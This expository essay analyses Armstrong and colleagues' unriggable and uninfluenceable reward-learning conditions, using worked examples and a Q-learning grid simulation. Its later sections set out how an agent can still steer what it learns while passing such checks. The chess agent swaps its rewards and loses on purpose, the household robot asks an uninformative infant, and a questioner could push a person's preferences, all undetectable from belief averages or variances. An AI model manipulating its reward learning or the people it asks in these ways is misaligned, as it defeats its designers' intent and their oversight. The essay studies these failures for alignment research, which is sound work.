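# Manipulation that remains possible under unriggable reward learning

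## Reward learning and the rule that its expected result cannot be moved

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, chooses actions to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that a reward function assigns to what happened. Good reward functions are hard to write. A designer usually starts with a rough approximation, sees the agent find an easy behaviour that scores well but helps nobody, then revises the function and tries again. In reward learning, the agent instead infers the reward function from evidence, such as a person's answers or corrections.

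Some agents learn a reward function while already acting on what they have learnt so far. Their actions then affect the evidence, and some possible findings would give them more reward than others. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) proposed a condition for such learning called unriggability, which requires that no choice of actions can shift the expected result. An agent whose learning meets this condition cannot push it, on average, toward whichever reward function is easiest to satisfy. Other kinds of steering remain possible, and identifying them requires the exact form of the condition.

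### The child and the two parents

Armstrong and colleagues use the running example of a child who is hesitating between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent, who answers "banker" or "doctor", and the first answer is final. Banking yields its rewards more easily, so the banker reward function, $R_B$, gives 10 and the doctor reward function, $R_D$, gives 1. These values are the same whichever parent the child asks and whatever that parent says; the answer only determines which function applies to the child. The child's only decision is which parent to ask.

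A history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, and a complete history is one that reaches the end of the episode. Here the episode lasts one step, so there are four complete histories: the child asks the mother and hears "banker" (MB) or "doctor" (MD), or asks the father and hears "banker" (FB) or "doctor" (FD). A policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action given the history. The child's policy is either to ask a particular parent or to choose between them with set probabilities.

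An environment gives the probability of each observation after each history and action. The example needs four environments, one for each pair of answers the parents would give if the child asked. They are labelled BB, BD, DB and DD, with the mother's answer first. The child does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior probability for each and updates these by Bayes's rule. Once the mother has said "banker", DB and DD have probability zero, and the probabilities of BB and BD are scaled up to sum to 1, keeping the same ratio.

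A reward function $R$ maps complete histories to numbers. A reward-learning process is a rule that gives a probability to each reward function for each complete history, $P(R \mid h)$. The child's process puts probability 1 on $R_B$ after MB or FB, and on $R_D$ after MD or FD. The rule need not resemble learning in the everyday sense. *Learning and manipulating learning* (Armstrong, 2020) acknowledges that the definition also covers an agent that writes down a reward function of its own choosing and then follows it.

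The agent picks the policy with the highest value, and the value of a policy $\pi$ after a history $h_m$ is

$$V(h_m, \pi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n)\, R(h_n).$$

The outer sum runs over the complete histories $h_n$, each weighted by its probability under the policy and the prior over environments. The inner sum scores each complete history by every candidate reward function, weighted by the probability the learning process gives that function at the end of that history. We call the result the nominal value because it counts reward by whatever function the agent ends up with. The designers had a particular function in mind, the intended reward function. They care about the score of the same behaviour under that function, its intended value, but the formula contains no term for this value.

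The inner sum of the formula assigns a single number to each complete history, so it is itself an ordinary reward function. An agent that "learns its reward" in this way is therefore maximising one fixed compound function from the start. For the child, this function assigns 10 to any history that ends in the word "banker" and 1 to any that ends in "doctor", so a child who seeks out the parent more likely to say "banker" is optimising correctly. Armstrong and colleagues point out that one cannot tell from the compound function whether the learning process behind it was a bad one, so they place their conditions on the process rather than on the agent's optimisation.

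### Cake, death and the question not asked

The condition goes back to a puzzle that Armstrong (2012), in *Cake, or death!*, borrowed from an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent is unsure whether it ought to give people cake or death, and assigns equal probability to the two utility functions (equivalent here to reward functions). One gives 1 for each cake, and the other gives 1 for each death. The agent can make one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can also ask its programmer which utility function is correct, without any loss of utility.

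In a naive design, the agent judges its future acts by its present half-and-half values. If it asks, it will produce either one cake, now worth 0.5 to it, or three deaths, now worth 1.5, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will go straight for the three deaths and get 1.5, so it doesn't ask. The fix is to score each outcome by the values the agent will hold in that outcome, as the formula for nominal value does. Asking then yields 1 or 3 with equal chances, an average of 2, so the agent asks.

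The fix fails in what Armstrong called the sophisticated version. Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". Asking would certainly lead to one cake, worth 1, while not asking keeps its credence evenly split between cake and death and lets it cause three deaths, for an expected value of 1.5. The agent therefore never asks, because its credence changes only when it hears the answer, even if it already knows what the answer would be. Armstrong (2015) observes in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* that if the options were instead three cakes or one death, the agent would scheme to have someone confirm "cake", and would give up some utility to bring that about.

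A reader of the 2012 post objected to its notion of a "world". If a world specifies what would happen under each strategy the agent might follow, then an agent that knows the programmer would say "cake" already knows it is in a cake world, and gains nothing by not asking. Armstrong's worlds included only what actually happens, so an agent that did not ask was in a third world where the question stayed open. The later definition of an uninfluenceable process uses a notion of a world very close to the reader's.

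In *Cake, or death!*, Armstrong proposed restricting how the agent's credences may change. For every action $a$ and every utility function $u$, the expected probability that $u$ is correct, given that the agent takes $a$, must equal the current probability that $u$ is correct. He called this conservation of expected correctness, and in the 2015 paper he called it conservation of expected ethics. The agent that foresees the answer "cake" violates this condition, because it expects that asking would move the probability of cake from 0.5 to 1.

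The model for the demand is a law about ordinary belief, which Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derived and named: the average of the beliefs one expects to hold later equals the belief one holds now. The derivation takes one line. Split a hypothesis $H$ according to whether some evidence $E$ turns up, and

$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \neg E)\,P(\neg E).$$

The right-hand side is the expected later belief. Someone who is 80% sure of a hypothesis, and expects with probability 0.9 to see a result that would raise this to 85%, must drop to 35% if the result does not appear. No plan for gathering evidence can raise one's confidence on average. Armstrong ties the law to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, roughly that someone who knows their future probability estimates should already hold them.

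The conservation law is a theorem for a Bayesian's beliefs about a fixed proposition. It need not hold for a reward-learning process, because the designers can choose any rule for $P(R \mid h)$. *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of a coin that an agent may inspect in an hour, and may also turn over before putting it back. Suppose the rule is to start at one half for heads and update on what the agent sees. The one half isn't a forecast, even though the rule looks like ordinary learning, because the agent has no settled probability for heads until it decides what to do. Designers of reward-learning processes must therefore build in conservation and check that it holds.

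The same check applies outside reward learning. A quantity is a martingale when its expected next value always equals its present value. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests whether language models' beliefs have this property by regressing the change in a model's belief on its initial belief. A nonzero slope means the change was predictable from the initial belief alone.

Older posts use another name for this condition. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* (2018) calls a process "unbiased" if the expected probability of each reward function does not depend on the policy, and "biased" otherwise. Armstrong later replaced "biased" with "riggable" because "bias" already had too many meanings, as a note at the start of *Rigged reward learning* explains.

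### Riggable, unriggable, uninfluenceable

At the end of an episode the learning process has put some probability on each candidate reward function. Mix the candidates in those proportions and the result is an average reward function,

$$e(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n)\, R.$$

This is again a map from complete histories to numbers, since one can add reward functions and multiply them by constants. The process is unriggable if, from every history, the expected value of $e(h_n)$ at the end of the episode is the same under every policy. Otherwise it is riggable. If the process is unriggable, a natural definition of the agent's belief partway through the episode is the expected final mixture, which does not depend on what the agent does next. These intermediate beliefs form a martingale.

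An uninfluenceable process satisfies a stronger condition, and one about causes. Imagine a table that lists, for each possible environment, the probability of each reward function being the right one. The agent never sees the table's verdict directly, since it sees only histories. But it can use a history to update its beliefs about which environment it is in, and then read off the corresponding mixture of rows. The process is uninfluenceable, given the prior, if some such table reproduces it:

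$$P(R \mid h_n) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n),$$

where $\mu$ stands for an environment. The agent's actions can change how much it finds out about $\mu$. They cannot change $\mu$, nor the row that goes with it. If no table will do, the process is influenceable.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable because the agent's beliefs about the environment $\mu$ obey conservation of expected evidence. Under any policy, the agent's later beliefs about $\mu$, averaged over all the histories it might see, equal its present beliefs. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, which requires a large enough set of environments.

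The child's learning process can fall on either side of both lines, depending only on what the child believes about its parents beforehand.

| The child's prior | Chance of "banker" from mother / father | Nominal value of asking mother / father | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents always agree: BB and DD, 1/2 each | 1/2, 1/2 | 5.5, 5.5 | uninfluenceable, so also unriggable |
| All four environments equally likely, 1/4 each | 1/2, 1/2 | 5.5, 5.5 | unriggable but influenceable |
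| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor": BD for certain | 1, 0 | 10, 1 | riggable |

When the parents always agree, the environment determines the reward function. The banker function applies in BB, where both parents say "banker", and the doctor function applies in DD, where both say "doctor". The child can learn which one applies by asking either parent. When the child knows for certain that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it learns nothing by asking. It chooses its reward function by choosing which parent to ask, and it asks the mother because that choice has the higher value under the value formula.

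With four equally likely environments, the numbers in the table match those for parents who always agree. The expected mixture is half $R_B$ and half $R_D$ whichever parent the child consults, and whatever odds it uses to pick one, so the process is unriggable. To show that it is still influenceable, we can suppose that some table of rewards reproduces it and look at the row for BD, where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor".

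Suppose the child asks the mother and hears "banker". BB and BD are then equally likely, and the child is certain of $R_B$. So the probabilities of $R_B$ in the rows for BB and BD must average to 1, and since neither can exceed 1, both equal 1. Now suppose the child asks the father instead and hears "doctor". BD and DD are then equally likely, and the child is certain of $R_D$, so by the same reasoning the row for BD must give $R_D$ probability 1. That row cannot give both reward functions probability 1, so no such table exists.

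If the parents disagree, there is no fact about which career is right for the child until the child creates one by choosing whom to ask.

The argument holds whenever BD or DB has any probability at all, so a one per cent chance that the parents disagree already makes the process influenceable. Unriggability requires the mother and father to be equally likely to say "banker", which happens exactly when BD and DB are equally likely. This is because the mother's chance of saying "banker" is the probability of BB plus that of BD, while the father's is the probability of BB plus that of DB. If one percentage point is moved from DB to BD in the prior with four equally likely environments, asking the mother is worth 5.59 and asking the father is worth 5.41. The process is then riggable, although the rule that turns answers into reward functions is the same as before. Both properties depend on the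 prior as well as the process, so one should be wary of any claim that a learning rule is unriggable if it doesn't specify the prior.

A learning process can sound careful and still be riggable. *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines two guards, one truthful and one a liar, and an agent that has to learn whether people prefer cake or death. The agent might be told to investigate until it is sure which guard tells the truth, then ask that guard and accept the answer. Suppose it is almost sure which guard is truthful, expects to hear "cake", and could produce death more easily. It does best to stop investigating just short of certainty, because the instruction doesn't commit it to any answer until it is sure. If it is powerful enough, it can use the delay to force the guard to say "death".

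A learning process can meet the conditions and still be a bad one. Armstrong (2018) notes in *Reward function learning* that "find out what the adult wants, then do the opposite" is uninfluenceable. The definitions concern how the agent learns, so the designers have to settle by other means whether it is learning the intended reward function.

### What an unriggable process guarantees

The clearest argument for insisting on unriggability is that riggable agents will give up reward to influence which reward function they learn. In the earlier example, the child knows that the mother says "banker" and the father "doctor". Suppose that asking the mother now reduces the child's reward by 1 under either reward function, perhaps because she lives further away. The child still asks her, because it then uses $R_B$ and gets 10 − 1 = 9, while the father's answer would have left it with 1.

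But asking the mother is worse than asking the father under either reward function. The banker function gives 9 for asking the mother and 10 for asking the father, while the doctor function gives 0 and 1. The child takes a penalty only to be judged by the banker function, which gives higher rewards.

Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy sacrifices reward with certainty if there is an alternative whose worst possible result is better than the policy's best possible result under every candidate reward function. They state in Proposition 6 that if the learning process is unriggable, a policy that maximises nominal value never does this, after any history.

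To prove this, suppose that one policy, Good, is certain to beat another, Bad, by every candidate function. Each candidate then has a threshold that is below every possible result of Good and above every possible result of Bad. An episode under Good ends with some mixture of candidates, and its score by that mixture must exceed the same mixture of thresholds. The nominal value of Good is therefore higher than the expected mixture of thresholds under Good. By the same reasoning, the nominal value of Bad is lower than the expected mixture of thresholds under Bad. If the process is unriggable, the expected mixture of candidates is the same under both policies, and so is the expected mixture of thresholds. This means Good has a higher nominal value than Bad, so Bad cannot be the best choice.

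The child's figures show where the argument needs unriggability. With thresholds of 9.5 for the banker function and 0.5 for the doctor function, asking the mother in the riggable case has a benchmark of 9.5, because it is certain to lead to the banker function, and asking the father has a benchmark of 0.5. The mother's 9 is below her benchmark and the father's 1 is above his, but the benchmarks are so far apart that this doesn't determine which value is larger. If the penalty stays but the four environments are equally likely, each parent leads to an even mixture of the two functions, so both benchmarks are 5. Asking the mother is then worth (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5 and asking the father (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5, so the child asks the father and avoids the penalty.

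Conversely, Armstrong and colleagues show that for any riggable process, one can replace the candidate reward functions with others, in a way that respects mixtures, so that the optimal policy sacrifices reward with certainty. Subtracting 1 from both functions whenever the child asks the mother is one such replacement. A riggable process that has so far done no harm may therefore have been harmless only because of the particular values its reward functions took.

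*Reward function learning* describes a further benefit of this rule, for training. In its example, a robot's task is either cooking or washing, and the robot sets the task itself by pushing a lever. Its best plan is to cook first and then go to the lever and select cooking. The trip earns no new reward and only makes the earlier cooking count in full. Training methods such as Q-learning go wrong on this plan because they credit each reward as it arrives, and when the robot cooks, its credence that cooking is the task is one half, so the cooking gets only half credit. If the task instead depends on the owner, who is equally likely to want either one and whom the robot cannot influence, half credit is correct on average. The robot then has no reason to go back and make its earlier work count.

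The guarantee is limited by the words "with certainty". An unriggable agent may still choose a policy that is worse in expectation for every candidate reward function, and *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives an example in which it should. Two functions are equally likely to be correct. Doing nothing leaves both at 0. Checking which one is correct and then maximising it raises that function to 1 and lowers the other to −2. Each function is correct half the time, so its expected result is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, which is worse than doing nothing. The nominal value of checking is still 1, because the agent scores the result only by the function that the check selects. The designers would want this behaviour if the check reliably finds the intended reward function. But if it selects the other one, the intended value is −2 while the nominal value is still 1, and this does not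 violate Proposition 6.

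## What a fixed expectation leaves the agent free to change

The nominal value is an average of products, each the probability of a reward function times the reward that function gives. Unriggability fixes the average probability, but the average product also depends on whether high probability and high reward tend to occur in the same histories.

### Splitting the nominal value

The nominal value splits into two terms, one for each of these influences. Armstrong and colleagues do not write the split down, so we derive it here from their definitions. Let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the average over complete histories $h$ under a given policy. Swapping the two sums in the value formula gives

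$$V = \sum_R \mathbb{E}\big[P(R \mid h)\,R(h)\big].$$

The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, a number that is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. So

$$V = \sum_R \mathbb{E}\big[P(R \mid h)\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(h)\big] \;+\; \sum_R \mathrm{Cov}\big(P(R \mid h),\, R(h)\big).$$

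We call the first sum the expectation term and the second the covariance term.

Unriggability fixes one part of the expectation term, the expected final probability of each reward function, $\mathbb{E}[P(R \mid h)]$. (Strictly, it fixes the expected mixture of the candidates. This determines each probability unless one candidate is a weighted combination of the others, and even then the expectation term is the expected reward under the same mixture.) The agent can still change the other part, $\mathbb{E}[R(h)]$, the average score that $R$ gives to its behaviour, by behaving differently. Once the probabilities are fixed, the expectation term is the expected reward under a single unchanging function, the average of the candidates, so an agent with only this term would be an ordinary reinforcement learner.

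A riggable agent can gain by changing the expected probabilities, as the child did by asking the parent it knew would say "banker". Because an unriggable agent cannot change them, anything it gains from the learning itself must come from the covariance term.

This term is a covariance, so it can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of $P(R \mid h)$ is the square root of the spread, which is the variance of later beliefs around their fixed average. If the agent's beliefs won't change, the spread is zero and so is the covariance.

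### A coin the agent may look at

In one example from *Learning and manipulating learning*, the agent can change the spread of the probabilities it might end up assigning to each reward function, but not their average. A coin has been tossed, and the agent has not seen the result. One reward function applies if the coin shows heads and another if it shows tails. If the agent looks, it will become certain of one function, with equal chances of either, and otherwise it will continue to assign each a probability of one half. The expected probability of each function is one half in both cases.

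The post doesn't assign rewards here, so suppose there are two tasks and time for only one. Each reward function gives 10 for its own task and 0 for the other. If the agent doesn't look, it has an even chance of picking the right task, so the nominal value is 5. All of this value comes from the expectation term, because a belief that stays at one half has zero covariance with everything.

If the agent looks, it always does the matching task, and the nominal value is 10. It does each task half the time, so its behaviour scores an average of 5 under each function, and the expectation term is still ½ × 5 + ½ × 5 = 5. The other 5 comes from the covariance between each function's probability and its score. The heads function has probability 1 exactly when the agent does the heads task, so the average of probability times score is ½ × 1 × 10 = 5. The average probability times the average score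 is ½ × 5 = 2.5, so the covariance is 2.5. The tails function contributes another 2.5.

The post contrasts looking at the coin with setting it to heads by hand. An agent that sets the coin and then carries out the heads task also has a nominal value of 10, but all of it is in the expectation term, because setting the coin raises the probability of the heads function from one half to 1. Unriggability forbids setting the coin but permits looking at it.

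The post also describes the difference between looking and not looking as one of variance, but the variance it counts is the uncertainty that remains: none after a look, and the maximum otherwise. Spread is the complementary quantity. If $p$ is the present probability of heads and $P$ the final one, then

$$p(1-p) = \mathrm{Var}(P) + \mathbb{E}\big[P(1-P)\big].$$

The left side is today's uncertainty, which is ¼ for a fair coin. If the agent looks at the coin, all of that uncertainty becomes spread; otherwise, it all remains uncertainty.

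### When spread is worth something

If the coin may be biased, an agent that must act on probability $p$ does the more likely task and expects $10 \times \max(p, 1-p)$. Plotted against $p$, this is a V with its lowest point at 5, when $p$ is one half, and its ends at 10. Looking at the coin moves $p$ to 0 or 1, so the agent then always expects 10, a gain of $10 \times \min(p, 1-p)$. The gain is 5 for a fair coin and 1 if the agent is already 90% sure.

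Partial evidence works the same way. Suppose a witness reports the fall of a fair coin correctly 80% of the time. The agent's belief in heads will move to 0.8 or 0.2, and either way it expects 8 from following the report. But some evidence spreads out the agent's beliefs without adding value. Suppose the agent's belief in heads is 0.8, and new evidence will raise it to 0.9 with probability ⅔ or lower it to 0.6 with probability ⅓. The agent will do the heads task in both cases, so it still expects ⅔ × 9 + ⅓ × 6 = 8. The covariance is zero because the agent's behaviour doesn't vary with its beliefs.

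The V is convex, meaning that between any two of its points it never rises above the straight line joining them. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function over a spread of beliefs is at least its value at the average belief. Economists model information in general the same way. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) represents a piece of information as a distribution of later beliefs whose average is the prior, and the decision maker's best expected utility as a convex function of belief. Unriggability likewise fixes the average of a reward learner's later beliefs but leaves their distribution otherwise open.

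### Good's theorem and its conditions

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of a Bayesian who acts alone. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on less is just as correct relative to its own evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out Good's proof and traces earlier versions to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's 1954 book on statistics.

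The proof compares two orders of operation. Let $f(j,k)$ be the amount that act $j$ contributes to expected utility through the possible result $k$ of an experiment. An agent that acts now must choose one act for all results, while an agent that waits can choose the best act for each, and

$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k).$$

With the fair coin, the heads task contributes 5 through heads and 0 through tails, and the tails task does the reverse, so the right side is 5 and the left side is 10. The two sides are equal only if one act is best whatever the result. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the waiting agent to a government that can pick the best tax regime for each state separately. The citizens' total income after tax is then at least as high as under any single regime applied everywhere.

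The inequality is certain, but it applies to a decision only under conditions that Skyrms spells out in *The Value of Knowledge*. Running the experiment must not itself lower the agent's utility, and it must not change the facts that determine the results of acting. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and is sure that it is dry because he lit it a little while ago, but lighting it used it up. The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes's rule and then choose the best act. Someone who expects a mindworm to make them believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows has no reason to run it.

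Ahmed and Salow add the condition that each possible observation must rule out all the others. Their counterexample is an unmarked clock face with one hand, which can point in 60 directions. An observer can tell the hand's position only to within one step. A bet on "odd" or on "even" costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of these are even, so the observer bets on "even" and loses. The same happens at every position, so anyone who knows this about themselves should refuse to look. The theorem also depends on standard expected utility theory. Ahmed and Salow show that it can fail for agents that dislike variable outcomes in ways the standard theory rules out. Skyrms shows that it fails in evidential decision theory, where an agent values an act partly for what the act is a sign of.

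Information can hurt a Bayesian who is not alone, because other people may act on it too. *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) works through a case in which one party decides what another party with different preferences will learn. If the second party learns the truth, it chooses an act that the first likes less than the one it would have chosen in ignorance, so the information has negative value for the first party. An agent can be in the first party's position when an overseer approves a plan only above some level of confidence.

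*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) states the most important condition for reward learning while discussing a related theorem by David Blackwell. More informative data are sure to help a Bayesian only if the loss, the measure of how badly things went, does not depend on the data. In a reward-learning process the measure of success does depend on the data, since $P(R \mid h)$ is a function of the history. An uninfluenceable process still meets the condition, because it can be rewritten as a table that assigns reward functions to environments, and a free look changes only what the agent knows about the environment. If the process is merely unriggable, how the agent gets the evidence may affect which reward function it ends up with, so Good's theorem does not guarantee that the intended value will rise.

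### Losing at chess on purpose

Armstrong and colleagues give an example in which the agent exploits this. The agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides its side. On heads it plays white and receives the reward function $R_{\text{white}}$, which gives 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. On tails it plays black and receives $R_{\text{black}} = 1 - R_{\text{white}}$. Before the toss, the agent may take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides. After a swap, if the coin lands heads, the agent plays white but is rewarded if black wins.

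The process is unriggable because each function has probability one half with or without the swap. But losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent swaps the functions and then deliberately loses.

The paper gives no odds, so suppose there are no draws and the agent, whichever side it has, wins 60% of the games it tries to win and loses 98% of those it tries to lose. The nominal value is then 0.6 without the swap and 0.98 with it. The designers wanted the agent to win with whichever side it was playing. The intended value is therefore also 0.6 without the swap, but only 0.02 with it, because the agent then wins only when it tries to lose and fails.

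The expectation term contributes nothing to the change. Without the swap, white wins 60% of the time when the agent has white and 40% when it has black, an average of 50%. With the swap, white wins 2% and 98% of the time, which also averages 50%. So each function gives the agent's behaviour an average score of 0.5 under both policies, and the expectation term is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.5.

Without the swap, the agent holds $R_{\text{white}}$ half the time and then scores 0.6 on it, so the product of the probability of $R_{\text{white}}$ and the reward under it averages 0.3. Subtracting the product of their averages, ½ × 0.5, gives a covariance of 0.05. The other reward function has the same covariance, so the total is 0.10. With the swap, the product averages 0.49, so each covariance is 0.24 and the total is 0.48. The total can be at most 0.5, because the probabilities and rewards lie between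 0 and 1, which limits their standard deviations to ½ and each covariance to ¼.

| Policy | Expectation term | Covariance term | Nominal value | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin: do not look | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Coin: look | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Coin: set it to heads by hand | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Chess: no swap | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Chess: swap | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The intended values for the coin assume that the designers wanted the task that the original toss selected.

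The spread of the agent's final beliefs is also the same under both chess policies. The agent always ends up certain of one reward function, and each is equally likely, so a designer who monitored both the average and the variance of those beliefs would see no difference. The swap changes which reward function goes with which side of the board. An unriggable agent can therefore gain by changing either the spread of its beliefs or the circumstances in which it comes to hold each one.

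The agent would still make the swap if doing so reduced the reward by 0.3 under both reward functions. The nominal value would be 0.68, still above 0.6, although the expected reward under each function would drop from 0.5 to 0.2. The guarantee against sacrificing reward with certainty does not prevent this. Any single game may end in a win or a loss for white under either policy, so neither policy is certain to beat the other.

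The incentive to change the functions depends on the agent's skill. An agent that won 99% of the games it tried to win would leave them alone, since losing on purpose succeeds only 98% of the time. A designer who tested the process with a very strong player might therefore see no manipulation, and then see it in a weaker player with the same learning rule.

### Why the covariance does not reveal manipulation

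Looking at the coin and swapping the chess rewards both raise the nominal value entirely through the covariance term, so nobody can tell honest learning from manipulation by computing that term. One has to know the intended reward function in each case and check whether the agent's final beliefs agree with it. In the chess example, if we replace the agent's final probabilities with the ones the designers intended, the covariance under the swap is −0.48 instead of 0.48, and the intended value is 0.5 − 0.48 = 0.02. But if the designers could write the intended reward function into the formula, the agent would not need to learn it.

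The same difficulty came up in the comments on *Reward function learning*. A reader proposed that a system should ask people the questions whose answers have the greatest value of information, and thought this would help them sort out their preferences without being particularly manipulative. Armstrong replied that the most valuable series of questions might be one that ends with a person asking for a lobotomy and permanent drugged pleasure. The reader objected that asking has little value if the system can foresee the answer. Armstrong responded that this is true only when the system asks because it needs the information, and not when the designers have programmed the answer to count as an endorsement.

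The reader also proposed conservation of expected evidence as a safeguard. A system that obeys it can never expect any series of questions to shift the score on average. Armstrong pointed out that this is the definition of an unriggable process. The chess agent passes both of the reader's tests, because it cannot foresee which reward function it will get and expects no shift on average, yet it reverses the purpose of the game.

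With people, there may not even be a settled intended function to check against. In the same exchange, Armstrong lists what happens when an AI asks someone about their preferences: the AI learns about them, the person learns about them too, and the person forms new ones. He argues that these effects cannot be cleanly separated, and that forming new preferences is essential because human preferences are so contradictory and incomplete. A rise in covariance after such a conversation could come from any of these three effects.

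If the agent scored every outcome with its present probabilities, the covariance term would be zero, because those probabilities do not vary between histories. This is the naive design from the cake-or-death puzzle, and one drawback is that the agent has nothing to gain by asking.

*Reward function learning* shows a further problem: the agent can abandon its own plans as its probabilities change. In its example, a robot's task becomes cooking when it enters the room with the pizzas and washing when it enters the room with the mud. The robot initially considers the two tasks equally likely, and its best plan is to do both, for a value of 0.6. But once it has cooked, it is certain that its task is cooking, so it switches itself off. By the values it started with, cooking and then switching off is worth only 0.45. The robot would therefore have a reason to constrain its own later choices. Scoring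 outcomes by the final probabilities avoids this conflict but brings back the covariance.

### Zero on average and zero in each case

Armstrong (2020), in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, compares his definitions with those of Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who study the same problem with causal diagrams. In a comment on the post, Ryan Carey suggested, as "one guess", reading the definitions in the language of medical trials. On this reading, a process is unriggable if the agent's decision has zero average effect on the reward function, and uninfluenceable if it has zero effect in each individual case. A drug that lengthens half of its patients' lives by a year and shortens the other half's by a year has no average effect on lifespan, though it affects every patient.

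The swap in the chess example is like this drug. Swapping changes the agent's reward function from $R_{\text{white}}$ to $R_{\text{black}}$ if the coin is going to land heads, and from $R_{\text{black}}$ to $R_{\text{white}}$ if it is going to land tails. These changes cancel only because heads and tails are equally likely. *Uninfluenceable agents* makes a similar point when it describes uninfluenceable as "unriggable in all background info about the universe", which means that the agent must be unable to control the expected result even after we fix the facts it does not know. In the chess example, once we fix how the coin lands, the agent's choice completely determines its reward function.

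For an uninfluenceable process, the "zero effect" in Carey's reading has to mean zero effect on the function that the environment has already selected, not on the agent's beliefs about it. When the coin lies on the table and the agent may only look, for example, the process is uninfluenceable. Looking doesn't change the function, but in each individual case it does change the agent's final belief from one half to certainty.

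The distinction is consistent with the partial converse that Armstrong and colleagues prove, by which every unriggable process has the same expected mixtures as some uninfluenceable one, provided the set of environments is large enough. In the chess example, their construction needs environments in which the coin would land heads if the agent left the rewards alone and tails if it swapped them, and others in which the reverse holds. It also assigns these environments reward functions that were not among the candidates, such as $\tfrac{3}{2}R_{\text{white}} - \tfrac{1}{2}R_{\text{black}}$. *Learning and manipulating learning* acknowledges that the enlarged set may have to include "impossible" environments. An ordinary coin lands the same way whether or not the agent has swapped its rewards, so with only the possible environments the chess process remains influenceable.

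## Choosing whom to ask and in what order

Few designers would let an agent swap its own reward functions, as the chess agent could. But an agent that learns by asking people can often choose whom to ask. If, as far as the agent can tell, each answer is as likely from one person as from another, an unriggable process allows it to choose between them on any grounds, including which of them is closer.

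### The nearer parent

Armstrong and colleagues tested this by simulating the child's choice between two parents on a grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the middle row, with the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. A pile of money is directly north of the start, and a stethoscope is directly south. The agent moves one square per turn, and the episode ends when it reaches the money or the stethoscope or walks into a wall.

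The banker reward function gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor reward function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for every turn. The answer from the first parent the agent visits determines which function applies. An agent that visits neither parent stays evenly split between the two functions. All four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, which is the same prior that made the one-step version unriggable but influenceable.

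The agent used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state and improves the estimates by trial and error. A state combines one of the 12 squares with one of three beliefs (banker, doctor or evenly split), so there are 36 states. The agent tried a random action a tenth of the time (an exploration rate of 0.1), and each episode lasted at most ten steps. The learning rate was 1/n, where n is the number of times the agent had taken that action in that state. The researchers ran the training 1,000 times and averaged the values.

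The agent learnt to visit the father. Going to him and then to the money or the stethoscope takes three turns, so the agent gets 9.7 if he says "banker" and 0.7 if he says "doctor", an average of 5.2. The researchers also trained an agent whose reward function depended only on what the mother would say. It learnt to visit her. That route takes five turns in all, so the agent gets either 9.5 or 0.5, an average of 5.0.

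The paper stipulates that the mother's answer is the correct one, so 5.2 is only the nominal value of visiting the father. The parents agree half the time, and the agent then averages 5.2. The other half of the time it pursues the wrong career and gets nothing but the step costs, −0.3. The intended value is

$$\tfrac12 \times 5.2 + \tfrac12 \times (-0.3) = 2.45.$$

The agent saves two steps, worth 0.2, and the designers lose 2.55 compared with a visit to the mother.

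They would have done better even if the agent had asked nobody. Going straight for the money takes one turn and has a nominal value of ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. The intended value is the same, because the mother would have said "banker" half the time. Visiting the father halves the intended value. The four combinations of answers are equally likely, so his answer carries no information about hers, yet when he says "doctor", the agent gives up a 50% chance of 10 for a 50% chance of 1.

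The harm from the shortcut depends on how often the parents disagree. Let $d$ be the chance that they do, with both kinds of disagreement equally likely so that the process stays unriggable. Visiting the father then has an intended value of $5.2(1-d) - 0.3d = 5.2 - 5.5d$, which exceeds the 5.0 from visiting the mother only if $d$ is below about 3.6%. The nominal value is 5.2 for every $d$, so the agent visits the father even when the parents are certain to disagree and his answer is always wrong.

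The same paper describes agents that refuse to ask, and agents that walk to a parent to hear an answer they can already predict. Those results come from priors that put all the weight on one combination of answers. Such priors make the process riggable, so the results do not show what an unriggable agent would do.

### The adult and the infant

*Reward function learning* gives the example of a household robot that has to find out whether its task is cooking or washing. It can ask an adult, who has an opinion, or an infant, who is one square closer but answers at random. The robot accepts the first answer it hears. Either person will move its credence in cooking from one half to 0 or 1, with equal chances, so asking either one passes the conservation test, which doesn't depend on whether the answer is true.

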